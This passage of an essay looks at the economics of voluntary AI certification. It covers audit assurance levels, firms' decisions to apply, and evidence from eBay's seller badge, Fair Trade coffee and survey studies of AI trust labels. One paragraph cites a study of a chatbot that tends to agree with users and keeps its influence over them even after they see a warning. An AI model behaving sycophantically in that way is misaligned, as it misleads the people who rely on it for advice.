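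The audit level a buyer needs depends on the claim. An assessor can count missed emergencies from outside, so AAL-1 could be enough for that. AAL-1 is less suited to checking a promise that the firm never trains its model on patients' conversations, because the auditor mostly takes the company's word about training. If the scheme owner made that promise stricter by also banning training on anonymised conversations, an AAL-1 audit would be no better at detecting violations. To detect them better, the scheme owner would first have to pay for a higher-level audit.

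A high assurance level also helps buyers know which system an audit covers. A developer may run dozens of versions of its systems, and an audit of the best-known one can be accurate and still mislead a hospital that has bought a customised version. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one in use. The access OpenAI offered its four evaluators went well beyond the outside testing typical of AAL-1.

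Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They called both dates uncertain and gave their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI and could gain from demand for audits.

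The levels describe the auditor's time, access and methods rather than how often its conclusions are right, which limits their use as a measure of rigour. A careless AAL-2 audit could produce more false passes than a careful AAL-1 audit. Repeat tests like those used in Gujarat could measure these error rates, at least for AAL-1 and AAL-2. Until someone runs them, a hospital can treat the level as a description of the auditor's effort and access.

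## When a certificate sets a developer apart

A developer will volunteer for an audit that costs $300,000 or more only if it expects to gain more than that from the result. It weighs this gain, called the label premium, against the assessor's fee, the cost of meeting the criteria, and the risk that outsiders learn it failed.

### The decision to apply

A certificate can separate careful firms from careless ones because applying costs a firm only the fee and any work it would not have done anyway. Suppose two firms sell hospital chatbots and a three-year certificate has a fee of $100,000. The careful firm already tests its product and would spend another $100,000 putting its records in order. The careless firm would have to spend $700,000 on tests it has never run. If the certificate is worth $500,000 to each firm, the careful one would gain $300,000 by applying and the careless one would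 lose $300,000. Only the careful firm applies, so hospitals can tell the two apart.

Only the careful firm applies at any premium between $200,000 and $800,000. Neither firm applies below that range. Above it, the careless firm runs the missing tests and also applies, which is good for patients, but the certificate no longer distinguishes the two firms. If the assessor would pass the careless firm without the tests, that firm would pay only the fee. It would then apply for a premium of $150,000, while a careful firm that insists on doing the paperwork properly would not.

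Firms are rarely sure of passing. Let *p* be the chance of passing, *W* the premium, *K* the fee plus the extra work, and *L* what the firm loses if people hear that it failed. The expected gain from applying is

pW − K − (1 − p)L

so a firm should apply if p is at least (K + L)/(W + L). For the careful firm, W is $500,000 and K is $200,000. If failures stay secret, L is zero and a 40% chance of passing is enough. If the scheme owner publishes them, an unknown start-up might lose $100,000 of business and would need a 50% chance. A famous laboratory whose failure made the news might lose $10 million and would need a 97% chance. Publishing refusals helps buyers, but it could keep the best-known developers away.

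Some schemes make applying less risky by letting applicants correct their faults. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss non-profit foundation developed for digital services. If its auditors find a fault, such as a poor privacy policy, the applicant can fix it and then receive the label. But buyers learn little from a pass, because a persistent firm can keep correcting faults until it gets one.

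### A scheme that is too easy or too hard

How high the threshold is also affects which firms apply. Suppose again that 100 chatbots have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, that hospitals pay $1,000 for each point they expect a chatbot to score, and that the check makes no mistakes. Before the scheme starts, every firm charges $50,000 per customer. The table assumes that a harder certificate costs more to earn.

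| Threshold | Cost of the certificate per customer | Firms that apply | Price with it | Price without it | Holder's gain compared with before the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3,000 | 95 | $52,500 | $2,500 | −$500 |
| 50 | $15,000 | 50 | $75,000 | $25,000 | +$10,000 |
| 80 | $30,000 | 20 | $90,000 | $40,000 | +$10,000 |
| 98 | $60,000 | 0 | – | $50,000 | – |

With the threshold at 5, nearly every firm has the certificate, and each of those firms is $500 worse off than before the scheme existed. None of them can afford to give it up, because hospitals would assume that a firm without it was one of the worst five and pay it only $2,500. An easy certificate can therefore be almost universal and costly to lose without setting any firm apart.

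With the threshold at 98, a certified firm could charge $99,000 but would keep only $39,000 after paying for the certificate. It would do better to go without one and charge $50,000, so nobody applies, although two of the 100 chatbots would pass. This complicates the idea of leaving a top grade empty until a product deserves it. The EU can do that for refrigerators because every manufacturer has to label its products. In a voluntary scheme, an empty grade may mean that no chatbot is good enough or that no firm thinks the grade is worth the money.

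### Where eBay's badge was worth most

These premiums are invented. The best measurement of a real premium comes from Elfenbein and colleagues, who studied the badge eBay gave top-rated sellers on its British site from September 2009 to October 2010. eBay reassessed sellers on the 20th of each month, so a seller might list an item on the 15th without the badge and an identical one on the 22nd with it. The researchers compared 16.3 million listings of this kind from nearly 23,000 sellers. Because the seller and the product were the same, the badge probably caused any difference in sales.

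An item without the badge had a 27% chance of selling. The badge raised that by 2.2 percentage points, or about 8%. The increase was about 7% after the researchers allowed for the better place in search results that came with the badge. They calculated that buyers would pay roughly 7% more (£0.89 at the median) for an item from a seller with the badge. Sellers did not raise their prices when they gained it, so they benefited by selling more. Over the first year this came to roughly £1,110 per certified seller.

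The badge was worth much more in some circumstances than in others:

- Its effect was about 50% larger in categories where 14% of listings had the badge than in those where 31% did.
- It was almost twice as large in categories with many small sellers as in those that a few sellers dominated.
- It was 45% larger for sellers with short records than for those with long ones.

The result for crowded categories is the least reliable because it depends on how the researchers measured concentration. With a simpler version of the same index, the difference was only 10%.

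eBay applied the same criteria in every category, so the result for rare badges doesn't show that a scheme owner can make a certificate more valuable by making it harder to get. In the researchers' model, a category has few badges because good service is harder to provide there, and buyers have more reason to worry about a seller without one. The finding suggests that a certificate with the same criteria is worth most where buyers often have trouble.

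Sellers with the badge also lost sales when their rivals gained it. When the share of listings with the badge rose by 10 percentage points, the chance of a sale fell by 0.4 points for sellers without the badge and by nearly twice as much for those with it. If the effect stayed proportional, a rise of about 30 points would cancel a seller's gain from its own badge. This is a rough extrapolation, since the share within a category rarely changed that much.

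### A famous laboratory and an unknown start-up

By analogy with eBay, a certificate should help an unknown start-up more than a well-known frontier laboratory. The start-up has no track record and probably sells a chatbot similar to dozens of others. The laboratory has few direct rivals, and buyers have already formed an opinion of it.

The eBay analogy is weaker for track records. A seller's feedback on eBay covered much the same thing as the badge, namely whether parcels arrived on time and as described. An AI laboratory is known mostly for what its models can do, and a hospital can't infer from that how often a chatbot misses an emergency. Buyers could therefore learn something new, even about the best-known developer, from a certificate that measured missed emergencies, though they might not realise they needed to know it.

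eBay charged sellers nothing for its badge, but an outside audit costs much the same however many customers a firm has. If an audit costs $300,000, a start-up with ten customers has to recover $30,000 from each, while a laboratory with 10,000 customers has to recover $30 from each. The developer that gains most per sale from a certificate may therefore be unable to afford it. A government could reduce this problem by charging nothing, as Dubai does, or by basing fees on revenue.

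Famous laboratories need the certificate least, but the scheme depends on their taking part because buyers judge an unfamiliar label partly by who holds it. To attract them, a scheme owner might have to offer something other than reputation, most obviously public contracts and legal protection.

### Fair Trade coffee and the cost of open entry

A generous reward attracts more holders, who then compete for it. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015) studied this with coffee in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*. The Fair Trade label is a promise to consumers that growers received a better price. Until 2008, its rules set a floor price of $1.21 a pound, or the market price if that was higher, plus a small "social premium". Any cooperative of family farmers could join if it met the standards and paid for inspections, but it still had to find a buyer at the Fair Trade price.

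The researchers used records from 1997 to 2009 of a Central American association that bought coffee from about 100 cooperatives and held certification for all of it. Sometimes the association sold part of a delivery as Fair Trade and part as ordinary coffee. The difference between the two prices for the same beans showed what the label was worth.

In 2001 the Fair Trade label added more than 60 cents a pound to the price of coffee, roughly doubling it. But so much certified coffee was on the market that the association could sell only 13% to 28% of its coffee as Fair Trade, and the share was lowest when the premium was highest. The premium averaged 4.4 cents a pound across all the certified coffee. Certification cost about 3 cents a pound, which producers have had to pay themselves since 2004. Growers had a net gain of 2.5 cents a pound over the whole period, but lost 1.2 cents a pound from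 2005 to 2009. The label brought the median Guatemalan grower $20 to $50 a year.

According to the researchers, cooperatives keep joining until the expected premium only just covers the cost of certification. If the social premium is 10 cents and certification costs 3 cents, joining stops being profitable once only 30% of certified coffee finds a Fair Trade buyer. Their statistical model estimates a similar share, about 32%, when the floor price doesn't matter, although the association never sold more than 28% as Fair Trade in any one year. The inspectors had no reason to limit the number of certifications, because the scheme paid them for each one.

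Government contracts for AI could work the same way. Suppose a government reserves 20 contracts a year for certified firms, each contract brings $300,000 of extra profit, and the certificate costs $100,000 a year. Firms will keep getting certified until there are 60 of them, each with a one in three chance of a contract, and on average they gain nothing. If the government doubles the profit on each contract, 120 firms get certified and the average gain is still zero.

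Open entry would also weaken self-enforcement. With a 20% chance of detection each year, a holder will keep meeting the criteria only if doing so costs no more than 64% of its premium, and entry raises that share to 100%.

AI differs from coffee in ways that could preserve the premium. Small farmers who could meet the Fair Trade standards grew about seven times as much coffee as the scheme sold, whereas a demanding safety test might admit only 15 firms to compete for the 20 contracts. De Janvry and colleagues accept that tighter entry rules could in theory preserve the benefit, but warn that growers would then be willing to make side payments to get in. The money firms spend on qualifying may also benefit patients. If most of the $100,000 goes on testing, patients gain from the work of all 60 firms, including the 40 that win nothing, but if most of it goes on fees and forms, the assessors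 benefit instead.

### What people say about AI labels and what they do

An AI certificate would help a developer even without any government reward if buyers preferred certified products. In an early test, Scharowski and colleagues asked a representative sample of 302 people to consider hypothetical uses of AI with and without the Digital Trust Label. Participants reported more trust in labelled systems and more willingness to use them. The effect was larger for high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, than for low-stakes ones, such as music recommendations or route planning. In separate interviews with 12 people, the label eased worries about privacy more than worries about whether the AI worked well.

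Later results are less encouraging. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In seal we trust?* that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. A government's name may therefore raise trust mainly among citizens who already trust the government. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that labels' effects on trust "are not universal".

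In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers.

| Adviser | Trust, out of 5 | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI with no quality mark | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI with a TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
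| AI with a mathematical proof that it follows the client's preferences | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences between the three AI advisers could easily be due to chance. In the TÜV poll described at the start, 73% of Germans called voluntary certificates and seals important, yet a TÜV certificate made no measurable difference here to trust or to the imaginary money. The description of the certified adviser warned that certification does not guarantee correct results, which few advertisements would mention. A real seal might persuade more people, partly because they would misunderstand it.

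The study cites older research on online shopping in which consumers treated a seal covering business practices and security as a sign of good products. A hospital that reads a Dubai seal's tier as a safety grade would make a similar mistake. Tausch and colleagues also told participants how their investment had turned out after five years, and this affected trust much more than the type of adviser did.

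Asking people to bid gets closer to a purchase. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak when they used personalised AI. The average bid was close to what the theory recommended, and people who chose the personalised service bid more than it predicted. But no assessor can guarantee that a chatbot will never miss an emergency, so the bids probably overstate what a realistic certificate would earn.

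People's stated views of an AI system can also change without changing how it affects them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Those who saw a warning about this tendency rated the chatbot as less trustworthy and said they were less likely to return to it, although the differences were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). The warning did not reduce the chatbot's influence on them. A warning isn't a certificate, but the result is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only stated trust.

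None of these studies looked at actual purchases of certified AI products. Sales of connected devices with a security label would be evidence from a related market, but the US Cyber Trust Mark stalled before manufacturers could use it. The evidence from real purchases comes mainly from eBay and appliances, where buyers usually know more about what they are getting than AI buyers do.

### Rewards that don't depend on consumers

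A certificate can be profitable even if consumers ignore it, as long as someone else rewards the developer for having it. How long each reward lasts depends on what happens to it once most rivals are certified too.

| Who rewards the certificate | Why they reward it | When most rivals have it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | They believe that certified products are better | The reward shrinks |
| Public buyers | A rule limits who can win contracts | No firm gains an advantage, but a firm without it loses the work |
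| Business customers | They require it of their suppliers | The same, unless customers drop the requirement |
| Courts | A law protects holders | The protection keeps its value |
| Insurers | Holders make fewer or smaller claims | The discount lasts as long as holders are safer |

Business customers can make a voluntary standard nearly compulsory. Papakonstantinou and colleagues give the example of SOC 2, an American auditing standard for how service companies protect customers' data. Large companies began to demand SOC 2 reports from their suppliers, and the standard spread without any law requiring it. A supplier now gains little advantage from having a report, because its competitors have one too, but it may lose contracts without one.

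Customers can require a certificate only if they recognise it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten ways of governing or assessing AI, including laws, standards and labels. They judged that only the Digital Trust Label gave a strong signal to the market and that ISO/IEC 42001 gave none. Investors might also reward a clear signal. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture capitalists that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with better responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

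Public buyers can create demand for a certificate faster, but they may reward something other than safety. Dubai's finance department urged government bodies to give AI contracts only to holders of the Dubai AI Seal, which made the seal valuable regardless of what it measured. The seal's tiers reflect a company's contribution to the local economy, so a developer that wanted those contracts had more reason to hire staff in Dubai than to reduce its chatbot's errors.

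Of the benefits a certificate can bring, legal protection depends least on what rivals or buyers do. If a certificate shields a developer from lawsuits, it is worth as much when 100 firms hold it as when one does. Developers would therefore still want it even if the scheme owner eased the criteria until every applicant passed and the certificate no longer informed buyers. California's 2025 bill would have given certified developers a legal presumption in their favour, but the final law only makes an audit relevant evidence.

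An insurer, by contrast, loses money if it rewards a meaningless mark. Suppose it expects to pay out $50,000 a year on a chatbot that meets the criteria and $90,000 on one that does not. With a perfect check, it could charge certified firms up to $40,000 less. With the error rates of the earlier example, in which a third of holders did not deserve their certificates, the difference drops to about $24,000. A more accurate check would earn holders a larger discount without any advertising. But insurers need years of claims to set such prices, and AI developers have produced few so far. One fault in a shared language model could also lead to claims against many certified firms at once, which would make an insurer hesitate to offer a discount.

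An opinion piece in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, proposes a voluntary AI rating modelled on American film ratings. It predicts that parents would buy more from developers that took part and that a rating would reduce those developers' legal risk, but it gives no data for either claim. A film rating tells parents which audience a film suits, not how good it is, so it is still informative when every film has one. A label such as "child-safe" or "suitable for mental health" could work in the same way for AI. It would help a hospital rule out chatbots made for other purposes, but it would not help the hospital choose the safest of those made for hospitals.

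### When a benefit makes a scheme less voluntary

A developer that earns 5% of its revenue from public contracts can ignore a rule that suppliers must be certified, but one that earns 80% cannot. Small firms are the least able to refuse. ProMarket puts the average start-up's operating budget at $55,000 a month, so a $300,000 audit would use up more than five months' budget.

Defenders of government certificate requirements usually argue that a government may choose its suppliers like any other customer, and that SOC 2 became just as hard to avoid without a law. This is reasonable for contracts if the requirement concerns what the government is buying. A hospital authority that wants proof of safe handovers is acting as a buyer. If it demanded the same certificate from a supplier of parking software, it would be using its purchasing power to regulate.

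The reply doesn't work for legal protection, because that protection would disadvantage people who, unlike the developer, never chose to join the scheme. A patient whom a certified chatbot had wrongly reassured would find it harder to win compensation because the developer had once passed a test. A government could limit this harm by requiring certified developers to carry insurance for injured patients, or by withdrawing the protection if a developer changes its product after the test.

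A benefit that matters only to some developers also makes a missing certificate harder to interpret. If only the half of the market that wants public contracts applies, a private clinic that rejects every uncertified chatbot could miss half of the good ones. For a missing certificate to be informative, the government would have to offer a benefit that nearly every developer wants, which would make it hard for developers to stay out.
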